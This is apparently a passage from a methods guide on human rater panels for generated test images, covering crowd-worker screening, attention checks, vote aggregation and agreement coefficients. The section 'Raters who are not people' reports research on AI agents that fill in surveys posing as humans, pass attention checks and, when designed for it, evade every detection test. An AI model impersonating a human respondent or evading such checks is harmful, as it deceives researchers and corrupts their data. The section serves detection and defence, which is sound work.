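Each screen showed three X-rays in random order, all meant to fit the same short clinical summary. Usually each generator supplied one, but in 12 of the 96 assessments a real X-ray replaced one of them. The two radiologists didn't know where any image came from, or whether any were real. They scored each image for realism and for how well it matched the summary, then chose the most realistic of the three.

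| Source | Realism (1 to 5) | Match with summary (−2 to +2) | Chosen as most realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 | 48% |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 | 37% |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 | 7% |
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | +0.75 | 92% |

The radiologists chose the hidden real X-ray 11 times out of 12, when guessing would have found it about four times, so they were clearly paying attention and able to see a difference. Obvious fakes would have provided the same check in the microtubule study.

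The real images averaged only +0.75 for match with the summary, on a scale that goes up to +2, although each summary should describe its own X-ray. One reason may be that some summaries mention a change since an earlier scan, which a single image can't show. This average is rough because it comes from only 12 images, but a tester who required a score of +2 would presumably reject some real X-rays as well as generated ones.

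The study can separate a bad generator from two better ones, but it is weaker at telling those two apart. In direct comparisons for realism, the radiologists preferred CompDiff to FairDiffusion 44 times to 35, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). CompDiff had a statistically significant lead in matching the summary, but the researchers settled on their reader analyses after looking at the results.

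It also can't show whether a different radiologist would agree. The 96 assessments covered 92 sets of images, so both radiologists judged only four of them. Even if they had chosen the same image in all four, the 95% lower bound on their rate of agreement would be only 47%. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis supports conclusions about other cases but not about other radiologists. They could have learned more from the same number of assessments by having both radiologists judge 30 sets, and the study would still have included 66 different sets.

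Both radiologists were co-authors. They couldn't see which generator had made an image, but anyone familiar with a generator's output may recognise its style. Koddenbrock and colleagues made the safer choice of excluding from their panel all authors and anyone who had helped train or select the model.

### Screening crowd workers

A tester usually knows who the experts are. With crowd workers, the tester knows little beyond a platform profile and has to screen them, roughly in this order:

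1. **Entry requirements.** Platforms can restrict a task to people with a high approval rate, the share of their past tasks that clients accepted. A tester might require 95%. This removes people who have often annoyed clients, but many of those tasks were opinion surveys with no right answers. Relevant experience may be a better filter. Guimarães and Perona recruited people on the platform Prolific who had evaluated AI output before.
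2. **A pilot run.** Ten or so people try the form and write down whatever confused them. If most of them stumble over the same image, the fault probably lies with the image or the wording.
3. **Example images.** Raters see what the classes look like, as they did in Weißl and colleagues' study.
4. **A qualification test.** Raters judge some images with established answers, and only those who do well enough go on to the real task.
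5. **Attention checks during the task.** These are questions with an obvious answer, which anyone who reads them should get right.

Published studies mostly report the last step, excluding raters who fail checks, and it removes many people. Weißl and colleagues recruited 30 raters per dataset on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, and about 20 remained after a single attention question. A study that restyled driving images collected 5,300 answers and kept 4,500. Each participant had answered either 100 or 200 questions, so the 800 missing answers correspond to four to eight people. In a 2026 psychology study, *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, one check removed 69 of 509 participants.

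### What an attention check catches

A rater who clicks at random will pass one attention check 1 time in 11 on a digit form with eleven options, and half the time on a yes/no form. Suppose 30 of 100 recruits click at random and the other 70 always pass. After one check, random clickers make up about 4% of the remaining raters with the eleven-option form and 18% with the yes/no form.

By the same arithmetic, if the ten people who failed the check in Weißl and colleagues' study were all clicking at random among eleven options, probably only one other random clicker passed. If the check had been a yes/no question, ten failures would imply about ten lucky passes, or half of the final panel.

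Each extra yes/no check halves the chance that a rater clicking at random will pass them all, so five checks leave a 1 in 32 chance. The correct answers should vary, because a rater who always clicks yes will pass every check whose answer is yes. The driving study handled this well by including one pair of pictures with the same road and one with completely different roads, but a rater clicking at random still had a 1 in 4 chance of passing both.

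Careful people can fail checks too. Participants in the psychology study had to type "fiSH" with exactly that capitalisation, and some of the 69 who failed may have been honest people whose phones corrected the spelling. At the end of the survey, participants were asked whether their data should be included in the analysis, and nobody said no.

An attention check is easy by design, so passing it shows only that the rater was paying attention at that moment, not that they can tell a closed 6 from a badly curled 5.

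### Measuring each rater's errors

Known-answer images can show that. These are images whose correct judgment the tester has established beforehand, mixed in with the others so that raters can't recognise them. Unlike attention checks, they should be about as hard as the real task. They should also include both good and bad test images, so that the tester can measure false acceptances and false rejections separately:

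$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{bad images passed}}{\text{bad images shown}}, \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{good images rejected}}{\text{good images shown}}$$

A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between a rater's false acceptance and false rejection rates. If 18 of 20 known-answer images are good, a rater who accepts everything scores 90%, with a false acceptance rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 0%.

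Short tests say surprisingly little about an individual. A rater with true accuracy $p$ gets $n$ images in a row right with probability $p^n$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^{\,n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Images, all judged correctly | 95% lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
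| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A rater who judges 20 out of 20 test images correctly could still get one image in seven wrong. If ten of the images were good and ten were bad, the rates of rejecting good images and accepting bad ones could each be as high as 26%. To show that a rater wrongly accepts fewer than 5% of bad images, the test needs 59 bad images, and the rater must reject them all.

Few crowd workers will sit through that. The tester can instead pool the whole panel's known-answer results, which gives a much better estimate of the average rater's errors, provided that different raters see different known-answer images. Otherwise the estimate depends too heavily on which 20 images the tester picked. Pooling doesn't reveal which raters are bad, which matters if the tester wants to weight some answers more than others.

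A short test can work as a filter. If the pass mark is 18 out of 20, a rater with a true accuracy of 95% will pass 92% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 80% will pass 21% of the time. The raters who pass will have been a little lucky on average, so their qualification scores will overstate their accuracy. The tester should estimate their error rates from new images during the main task.

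Finding suitable known-answer images is the hard part. Ordinary test images have trusted labels, and static is certainly not a digit, but both are too easy, and raters who do well on them may do much worse on generated images. An ambiguous generated image may have no right answer beyond how people read it. One option is to blur or distort real handwritten digits, whose labels people already trust, until they are about as hard to read as the generated ones. After enough blurring, though, "not a digit" becomes the right answer. Another option is to have a larger, carefully supervised group judge some generated images and use those on which nearly everyone agrees. These images will be somewhat easier than the rest, so error rates measured on them will be somewhat too low.

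### Examples, feedback and fatigue

Example images show raters what the classes look like, but they also affect how strictly raters judge. Someone who has just seen ten neat digits may reject a crooked one they would otherwise have accepted. The examples should therefore include some ugly but acceptable digits and some that raters should reject, with a sentence explaining each.

Feedback after each answer is useful in the qualification test, where the tester knows the answers. With the generated images, telling raters whether they matched the expected label would be a mistake, because they would soon learn to agree with the generator they are meant to check.

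Training raters changes what a realism study measures. The microtubule experts knew the task but had not been told what the generated images looked like. If they had first practised on 50 pairs with feedback, they might have noticed some telltale texture and done much better. Their score therefore applies to experts seeing such images for the first time.

The number of images per rater varies widely. Riccio and Tonella's surveys had about ten, the microtubule study had ten pairs, Guimarães and Perona's raters averaged 100 images, and some people in the driving study answered 200 questions. Short sessions limit fatigue but leave no room for known-answer images. Long sessions allow researchers to assess each rater, but raters may tire or their standards may drift. After fifty strange digits, a rater may accept shapes that they would have rejected at the start.

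Testers can watch for fatigue by spreading known-answer images across the session and showing a few images twice. They should also give every rater a different order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same images. One rater's results will rarely prove a decline. For example, a rater might get 20 out of 20 known-answer images right in the first half and 17 out of 20 in the second. If the three errors were spread at random over the 40 images, all three would still fall in the second half 12% of the time. An average drop of that size across 30 raters would be clear evidence of a decline.

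### Raters who are not people

Every method so far assumes that a person is answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself and concluded that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". The agent passed Westwood's attention checks. A January 2026 comment, *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, explains that this is unsurprising because researchers designed such checks to catch people who weren't concentrating, and a language model follows instructions easily.

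An AI respondent may harm an image panel more than a person who clicks at random. Random answers lower the agreement between raters, so the tester has some chance of noticing them. An AI model will probably give sensible, consistent answers and do well on known-answer images. But the panel is there to supply human readings, and an AI respondent supplies the output of another image-recognition program instead. If that program misreads the curled 5 as a 6, as the system under test did, the panel may discard a real failure.

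How common this is depends heavily on the platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught many agents and almost no people. One measured typing rhythm, one asked for things that AI can do and people can't, two hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and one was Google's reCAPTCHA. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms:

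| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The in-person group is essential for interpreting this table. More than 16% of those people failed some of the seven discarded tests, and without them the researchers might have mistaken failures on a hard question for evidence of AI agents. The platform figures may still include people who broke the rules without using an agent, for example by looking up answers and pasting them in.

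There were enough suspect answers to change a result. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did (an average of 2.33 against 0.86). After Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The table doesn't show how many of Weißl and colleagues' raters were human, because their study took place earlier, when such agents were less capable. Nobody can rerun the study on the same platform either, because Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to the service's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*.

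In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected on a well-run platform. They point out that Prolific and CloudResearch track each participant's identity and behaviour over time, check their devices and look for unusual patterns across surveys. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Later results from Zhang and colleagues partly support the critics' argument, since Prolific's 6.0% was not significantly different from the in-person figure. The results from Mechanical Turk suggest that Westwood's worry was justified there.

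People who ask a chatbot for help with only some of the questions are harder to count. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, logged copying and pasting on a page with an open question and found that 45% of their Prolific participants had done one or both. That figure is compatible with the 6.0%, because pasting isn't proof of AI use and Zhang and colleagues' tests may miss people who get help only occasionally. Rilla and colleagues also cite a crowd-work study in which up to 24% of workers used a language model although the researchers had asked them not to.

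Nobody seems to have measured chatbot use among raters on image panels. Raters have little reason to ask a chatbot about a handwritten digit, because asking takes longer than reading it. Crowd workers are much more tempted when they have to decide whether a picture shows an electric ray or a stingray, which is another reason to give such questions to experts.

Recruiting experts through an open link can also bring in AI-written responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that was advertised partly through social media in September 2025 and was expected to get about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. Inviting known experts individually would avoid this.

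For a crowd panel, the most effective test that Zhang and colleagues found analyses typing, so it doesn't work on a form where raters only click. To use it, a tester can add a box that asks raters to type a sentence about what made an image hard to read. Rilla and colleagues report that blocking copy and paste and asking people not to use AI reduce its use to some extent. They suggest visual illusions as a further check, since current models often get altered versions wrong, but they expect this weakness to fade.

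Testers will have to keep changing their methods. An agent whose designer knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests passed every one it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people 8.2 minutes, and it cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment, so for now it would lose money. A tester who needs more certainty can have 20 or 30 people judge a sample of the images in a supervised room and compare their answers with the online panel's.

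## From several answers to one verdict

If three raters answer 5, 5 and 6 for the altered 5, the verdict depends on the aggregation rule. The usual choices are:

- Under a majority rule, the panel accepts an image if more than half of its raters accept it.
- Under a two-thirds rule, at least two thirds of them have to accept it. With three raters this is the same as a majority, but with five it takes four acceptances instead of three.
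- Under a unanimity rule, a single rejection is enough to throw the image out.
- Some researchers drop the image if raters split. They count it as valid if everyone accepts it and as invalid if everyone rejects it, and they remove it from the data if the answers are mixed.

Requiring unanimity and dropping images with split answers yield exactly the same accepted images. But a split image counts against the generator under unanimity and is left out of the statistics if splits are dropped.

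The tester also has to decide what counts as acceptance. If five raters answer 5, 5, 6, 6 and "not a digit", four of the five see a digit, but no digit has a majority. Many researchers let the most common answer win and call this a majority vote too. With the answers 5, 5, 6, 8 and "not a digit", the 5 would win with two votes out of five, which is weak evidence that the system made a mistake. It is safer to first turn each rater's answers into a yes or no (did this person confidently see a 5?) and then apply the rule to those.

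### How many bad images get through

Take raters who each accept 95% of valid images and 20% of invalid ones, and suppose that 30% of the images are invalid. Suppose also that raters make their mistakes independently, so that one rater's mistake on an image makes the next rater no more likely to get it wrong. If each rater accepts an image with probability $a$, the chance that at least $t$ out of $n$ raters accept it is

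$$A(a) = \sum_{k=t}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, a^k (1-a)^{n-k}$$

For a majority of three, $t$ is 2 and the sum is $3a^2(1-a) + a^3$. This comes to 0.993 for valid images and 0.104 for invalid ones. For unanimity only $a^3$ remains, which gives 0.857 and 0.008. If a share $q$ of all images is invalid, the invalid share of the accepted images is

$$\frac{q\,A(0.20)}{q\,A(0.20) + (1-q)\,A(0.95)}$$

| Acceptances needed | Valid images accepted | Invalid images accepted | Invalid share of accepted images |
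|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95.0% | 20.0% | 8.3% |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 99.3% | 10.4% | 4.3% |
| 3 of 3 (unanimity) | 85.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 99.9% | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 4 of 5 (two thirds) | 97.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 77.4% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Requiring all three raters to accept an image removes nearly all of the bad images, but it also rejects one valid image in seven. Requiring four acceptances out of five removes more bad images and rejects fewer valid ones, but it takes two more answers per image.

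Whether a majority rule is the best use of three answers depends on what the tester wants. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when it makes as few errors as any rule could. The test is what to do with an image that two raters accept and one rejects. In the example, the odds that such an image is valid are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.20}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.05}{0.80} \approx 3.3$$

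or about 77%, so accepting it is the better bet. Out of 1,000 images, the majority rule gets 36 wrong, a single rater gets 95 wrong and three-rater unanimity gets 102 wrong. Unanimity therefore produces more errors in total than one person working alone, although nearly all of them are false rejections. It becomes the better rule if a false acceptance does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false rejection.

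The best rule also depends on how many of the images are invalid. With these raters, a majority of three minimises errors when between 2% and 58% of the images are invalid. Above 58%, an image with two acceptances and one rejection is more likely to be invalid than valid. Some generators probably exceed that level. In the study by Maryam and colleagues, for example, only 22 of 95 house numbers from the diffusion model counted as valid. If 77% of a batch is invalid, as in that sample, an image accepted two to one has only about a 30% chance of being valid, so a majority rule would accept these images even though most of them are invalid.

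### Unanimity in a 2018 contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed an early strict unanimity rule for the contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Some teams would submit models that tell birds from bicycles, and others would try to fool them. Attackers could submit any picture, so there would be no existing label and people would have to decide what each one showed.

At least three raters would judge each image. The form asked separately about a bird and a bicycle, with four possible answers to each question. To choose "Definitely yes", a rater had to be "confident that no other tasker will guess 'no'". An image counted only if every rater answered "Definitely yes" for one object and "Definitely no" for the other. The object also had to be real, fully visible and at least half the size of the image.

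The strictness was appropriate because a single accepted image would break a model's defence, and a defence had to survive 90 days to win the main prize. If an overly cautious rater rejected a good image, the attacker could upload a similar one.

But repeated attempts can also defeat a unanimity rule. Three raters who each accept 20% of bad images will all accept the same bad image 0.8% of the time. The rules allowed a team ten attacks a day, so a team that sent only bad images would have an even chance of getting one through within nine days and would almost certainly succeed within 90. Brown and colleagues planned to give raters examples and monitor them continuously, which should have kept their error rate below 20%. But even if each rater accepted only 5% of bad images, the team would have an 11% chance of getting one through within 90 days.

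The contest rules therefore included a review board. Defenders could appeal against an accepted image, and the board would either ask more raters or decide itself. Before awarding the main prize, the board would also re-examine the images that raters had rejected, to confirm that they were invalid. Panel studies could copy this. A tester who requires unanimity and finds few failures should have someone check the rejected images before reporting the result, because any missed failures would be among them.

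### Mistakes that all raters share

These figures depend heavily on independence, which is also the main assumption of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, and each is independently right with probability $p$. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% if $p$ is above one half, but falls if $p$ is below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both optimistic conclusions, that larger groups do better and that huge ones are practically infallible, as controversial.

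Adding raters makes a panel more likely to reach the wrong verdict on an image that most people misjudge. The raters in the example are right about 95% of valid images and 80% of invalid ones. Because both figures are above one half, a large enough panel would almost never be wrong if every image were equally hard. But the 80% is an average, and some images are harder than others. Suppose that an invalid scribble looks enough like a 5 for 60% of people to accept it. A majority of three raters will accept it 65% of the time, a majority of 11 will accept it 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 will accept it 98% of the time.

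Now suppose that one invalid image in ten fools everyone. To keep the average false acceptance rate at 20%, let each rater accept 11.1% of the other invalid images, independently as before. The errors on valid images stay the same too. A check of individual raters would find nothing different, but the panels do much worse:

| Acceptances needed | Invalid share of accepted images, independent errors | Invalid share, some errors shared |
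|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.02% | 5.2% |

The images accepted by three-rater unanimity now include twelve times as many invalid ones. Unanimity gives hardly cleaner results than a majority rule, yet it still rejects one valid image in seven. Going from three to five unanimous raters makes the accepted set slightly worse, because the extra raters reject more valid images while the invalid images that fool everyone stay in. With a majority rule, extra raters help a little, but even an enormous panel would leave 4.1% of accepted images invalid.

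Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why this kind of limit is normal. Condorcet's independence assumption requires that nothing connects the votes except the truth. But jurors all hear the same evidence, and if it is misleading, it misleads all of them. They prove that as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

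Raters all see the same picture and fill in the same form, so they can all make the same mistake. A generated digit is whatever competent readers take it for, so an error shared by the whole panel must come from some difference between this panel and competent readers in general. For example, the form may offer only one plausible answer, or nobody on the panel may know what an electric ray looks like. Recruiting more people of the same kind to fill in the same form won't help, but changing the form for half of the raters or adding a few experts might.

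A tester can use images with known answers to check whether raters make the same errors. If three raters with a 20% false acceptance rate each judge the same 100 invalid images, all three should accept about one image if their errors are independent, and about ten in the shared-error example. This only works if the known-answer images include the kinds that fool people, and the tester may not know what those are.

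### What happens to the images that split the raters

Riccio and Tonella defined their validity rate as the share of all generated images that people considered valid, but their published percentages leave out the images on which the two raters disagreed. The effect is large for house numbers. The table gives the counts for the 100 house-number images from each generator, which can be recovered from their comparison with automatic validators. The last column gives the range of validity rates that would have been possible if further raters had settled every disagreement.

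| Generator | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Published validity | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 70 | 3 | 27 | 96% | 70–97% |
| Sinvad | 67 | 7 | 26 | 90% | 67–93% |
| Feature Perturbations | 61 | 14 | 25 | 81% | 61–86% |
| DeepXplore | 52 | 16 | 32 | 77% | 52–84% |
| DeepJanus | 46 | 30 | 24 | 61% | 46–70% |

DeepXplore's 77% covers only the 68 images on which the raters agreed, of which they accepted 52. Both raters accepted only 52% of all its images. The generators rank the same by either figure, but their ranges overlap so much that the images on which raters disagreed could have reversed most of the ranking.

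The choice of denominator also affects the count of true failures. The panel confirmed about 41 of DeepXplore's 100 logged failures, because the published 79% label preservation applies only to the 52 accepted images. Multiplying 79% by the published 77% validity would suggest about 61.

Dropping splits raises the reported validity whenever more images get two acceptances than two rejections. If 70% of the images are valid and two raters like those in the worked example judge them, a tester who drops the splits will report 77%. These raters split on about 16% of all images, and 59% of those are invalid, twice the rate in the whole batch.

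*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a two-thirds rule that left 21 of 108 pairs of road pictures without a verdict. Of those 21 pairs, 18 came from the half that an automatic check had rejected. Any percentage based on the remaining 87 pairs therefore describes an easier set of pictures than the one the researchers selected.

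Maryam and colleagues also write that they excluded disagreements, but they still count those images in the denominator of their percentages. For the diffusion model's house numbers, they report a validity of 23.16%, which is 22 of all 95 failing images. The other rows of their results are calculated the same way. An image that split the raters therefore lowers the reported validity as much as one they rejected.

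The two papers' published validity rates are therefore not comparable. Sinvad, which used a VAE for house numbers, scored 90% in Riccio and Tonella's study, while the VAE-based generator in Maryam and colleagues' study scored 39% at the larger noise setting. With all images as the denominator in both studies, the figures are 67% and 39%, which narrows the gap from 51 points to 28. Splits can't be excluded from Maryam and colleagues' rates, because they don't report how many there were. In the earlier study, an average of 27% of pairs disagreed on house numbers. If the same share disagreed in Maryam and colleagues' study, excluding splits would raise the diffusion model's rate from 23% to 32%.

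Researchers can prevent this confusion by publishing how many raters accepted each image. Anyone could then apply a different rule or denominator to the same answers.

Even full counts from two raters leave a lot open, since the range of 52–84% for DeepXplore concerns the panel's verdicts, and the true share of valid images could be outside it. Three very different sets of raters with independent errors would all be expected to produce exactly 52 double acceptances, 16 double rejections and 32 splits:

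| Valid images each rater accepts | Invalid images each rater accepts | True share of valid images |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 36% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 76% | 0% | 89% |

Nothing in the paired answers can tell these cases apart. A tester needs either known-answer images or more raters per image.

### Estimating errors and labels together

With more raters, a tester can estimate how reliable each one is without knowing any of the right answers. The standard method, from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, starts with a rough guess at either which images are valid or how often each rater is wrong. It then alternates between using the estimates of which images are valid to calculate each rater's error rates and using those rates to work out which images are probably valid, improving each estimate in turn.

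Each rater $j$ has an error matrix whose entry $\theta^{j}_{d,t}$ is the probability that the rater answers $d$ when the truth is $t$. For accept-or-reject answers, the rater's acceptance rates for valid and invalid images determine the whole matrix. Let $W_i(t)$ be the estimated probability that the truth about image $i$ is $t$, $\pi_t$ the estimated share of images for which the truth is $t$, and $d_{ij}$ rater $j$'s answer about image $i$.

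1. Start with the votes. If two of three raters accept an image, set its probability of being valid to 2/3.
2. Update the error matrices by counting each rater's answers, with every image weighted by its current probability. The sums run over the images that the rater judged:

$$\theta^{j}_{d,t} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,d_{ij}=d} W_i(t)}{\sum_i W_i(t)}$$

3. Set $\pi_t$ to the average of $W_i(t)$ over all images.
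4. Update each image's probabilities, using the new error matrices:

$$W_i(t) = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j \theta^{j}_{d_{ij},t}}{\sum_s \pi_s \prod_j \theta^{j}_{d_{ij},s}}$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing, then give each image its most probable verdict.

Suppose that after some rounds, the estimates for raters A and B are the familiar 95% and 20%, while rater C accepts nearly everything, 98% of valid images and 90% of invalid ones. Rater A rejects an image, and B and C accept it. A majority rule would accept it too. In step 4, the odds that it is valid are

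$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.05}{0.80} \times \frac{0.95}{0.20} \times \frac{0.98}{0.90} \approx 0.75$$

which is a probability of 43%, so the verdict is a narrow rejection. C's acceptance hardly changed the odds. A rejection from C would have divided them by five, because C rejects 10% of invalid images but only 2% of valid ones. A scheme that gives each rater a single weight can't make this distinction.

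Dawid and Skene's method seems to have an advantage when raters differ. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared ways of combining three to seven labels per product name, with some deliberately unreliable annotators. The method beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points of accuracy. Its lead fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without the unreliable annotators. The lead rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed correct matches more often than they made false ones.

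The same comparison included a simpler rule that gives each annotator one weight, based on how often they agree with the consensus. With three annotators, this produced the same result as plain voting. Because each person's vote is a third of the consensus it is compared with, even a bad annotator agrees fairly often, and all the weights end up nearly equal. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), which concerns AI models used as judges, also found in simulations that learned weights did better than plain voting when six judges varied in quality and made independent errors.

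### When plain voting does better

The strongest evidence against the method comes from medical imaging. Doctors often outline a tumour differently, and a program called STAPLE combines their outlines by applying Dawid and Skene's model to every pixel, with "inside" and "outside" as the possible answers. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* by Renjie He (2026) tested STAPLE on artificial ellipses with simulated raters, so that the right answer was known exactly. The scores measure overlap with the true shape, where 1 is a perfect match. Each is an average over ten runs with five raters:

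| Share of the picture inside the shape | Majority voting | STAPLE |
|---|---|---|
| 29.1% | 0.932 | 0.911 |
| 19.6% | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 9.3% | 0.885 | 0.431 |
| 4.9% | 0.841 | 0.281 |
| 0.5% | 0.556 | 0.046 |

Voting did better every time, and by a huge margin when the shape was small. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop. When few pixels are inside the shape, the program has little data for estimating how often raters recognise them. It then assigns those pixels a lower probability of being inside, which leaves even less data for the next estimate, until it labels the whole picture "outside".

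The scores don't quite fit that account, because an answer of "outside" everywhere would score 0. A score of 0.281 could mean that the program found only about a sixth of the shape, or that it drew a region about six times too large. The second seems more likely, because in another of He's experiments, STAPLE with five raters gave roughly the same result as a vote in which one or two "inside" answers were enough. If the region was too large, the program accepted the rare answer far too often.

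For an image panel, a small shape corresponds to a batch in which one verdict is rare, such as one where 95% of the images are valid. The tester then has very few invalid images from which to estimate any judge's false acceptance rate.

The method also assumes that a rater is equally reliable on all images with the same true verdict. In a simulation with six raters, three were good on the left half of the picture and poor on the right, and the other three were the reverse. Voting scored 0.789 and STAPLE 0.504. A panel has the same problem if some raters know sharks and others know birds, because a single error matrix per rater averages over both subjects.

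If several raters make the same error, the model counts their agreement as independent confirmation and raises its estimate of their reliability, which makes the wrong verdict look even more certain.

The result can also depend on the starting guess. Across 20 starts, the best and worst overlap scores differed by about 0.54 with three or five raters, but by 0.03 with ten. The paper reports that 95% of starts ended in a worse solution than the best one found. This figure is less informative than it seems because it is exactly 19 starts out of 20 for every panel size, which would happen if each start ended at a slightly different value and only one could be the best.

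The paper recommends majority voting as the default for up to ten raters. Its evidence is weaker than a trial on a real image panel would be, because all of its tests used simple artificial shapes, and pixels in an outline differ from separate test images. Still, typical panels are a poor fit for Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each rater's error rates. Riccio and Tonella's raters, for example, judged only about ten images each, far too few for such estimates.

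A tester with known-answer images can avoid most of these difficulties. The tester can use the panel's pooled error rates on those images in step 4 instead of estimating them from the answers being judged. With enough raters and images to run the full method too, the tester can compare that method's verdicts with the majority's. Images on which the verdicts differ are good candidates for a few more raters.

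## Measuring how far raters agree

A panel's verdicts are more convincing if a second panel would reach the same ones. Testers rarely pay for a second panel, so they check how often raters within the first one agree. In Riccio and Tonella's study, pairs of raters agreed on whether the image was valid for 99 of DLFuzz's 100 handwritten digits and 68 of DeepXplore's 100 house numbers.

The 68% agreement rate is only about 12 points above chance. Raters in that batch also accepted 68% of the images on average. Two people accepting images at random at that rate would both accept 46% and both reject 10%, so they would agree on 56%.

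These figures measure only whether raters agree that an image is valid. If one rater sees a 5 and the other sees a 6, they count as agreeing because both called the image valid. A tester who cares about label preservation should also calculate agreement on the digit itself.

### Four ways to correct for chance

Many agreement coefficients share one form, as Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out:

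$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of answer pairs that match. If four of five raters accept an image, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so that image contributes 0.6. $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficient is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance.

The coefficients differ in how they define $A_e$. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, uses each rater's own habits. If rater A accepts a share $p_A$ of the images and rater B accepts a share $p_B$, then

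$$A_e = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

This requires the same two people to judge every image, which rules it out for most crowd panels.

Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's answers. With $p$ for the share of all answers that are acceptances,

$$A_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Different people can judge different images, as long as every image gets the same number of answers.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement, as $1 - D_o/D_e$. $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement between two answers drawn at random from the whole pile, without putting the first one back. For $M$ accept-or-reject answers with none missing,

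$$D_e = \frac{M}{M-1} \times 2p(1-p)$$

Apart from the factor $M/(M-1)$, this gives the same result as Fleiss' kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, equates alpha for two raters with Cohen's kappa, but by the formula above, alpha follows the pooled version. Alpha also lets the tester choose how to measure the distance between two answers. With squared differences, realism scores of 4 and 5 are 1 apart, and 1 and 5 are 16 apart.

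Gwet's AC1 starts from a different idea of chance, which *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* calls "occasional guessing". Some images are easy, and everyone judges them correctly. On the hard ones, raters flip a coin and agree half the time. AC1 estimates the share of hard images as $4p(1-p)$, and half of that gives

$$A_e = 2p(1-p)$$

When raters accept nearly every image, this formula implies that few images were hard to judge and that little of the agreement was due to chance, whereas Fleiss' kappa treats the same agreement as expected by chance.

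James's guide also covers which designs each coefficient can handle:

| Coefficient | Raters per image | Missing answers | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two, the same throughout | No | In a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, equal for all images | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | In a variant called AC2 |
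| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Yes | If scores count as numbers |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits realism scores from 1 to 5. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between images:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{images}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{images}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance among scores for the same image. The right version of the ICC depends on whether the same raters score every image. ICC(1,1) is for studies in which different raters score each image. If the same raters score all of the images, ICC(2,1) counts a constant difference between raters, such as one always scoring a point lower, as disagreement, while ICC(3,1) ignores it. A tester who will compare the scores with a fixed cut-off should therefore use ICC(2,1).

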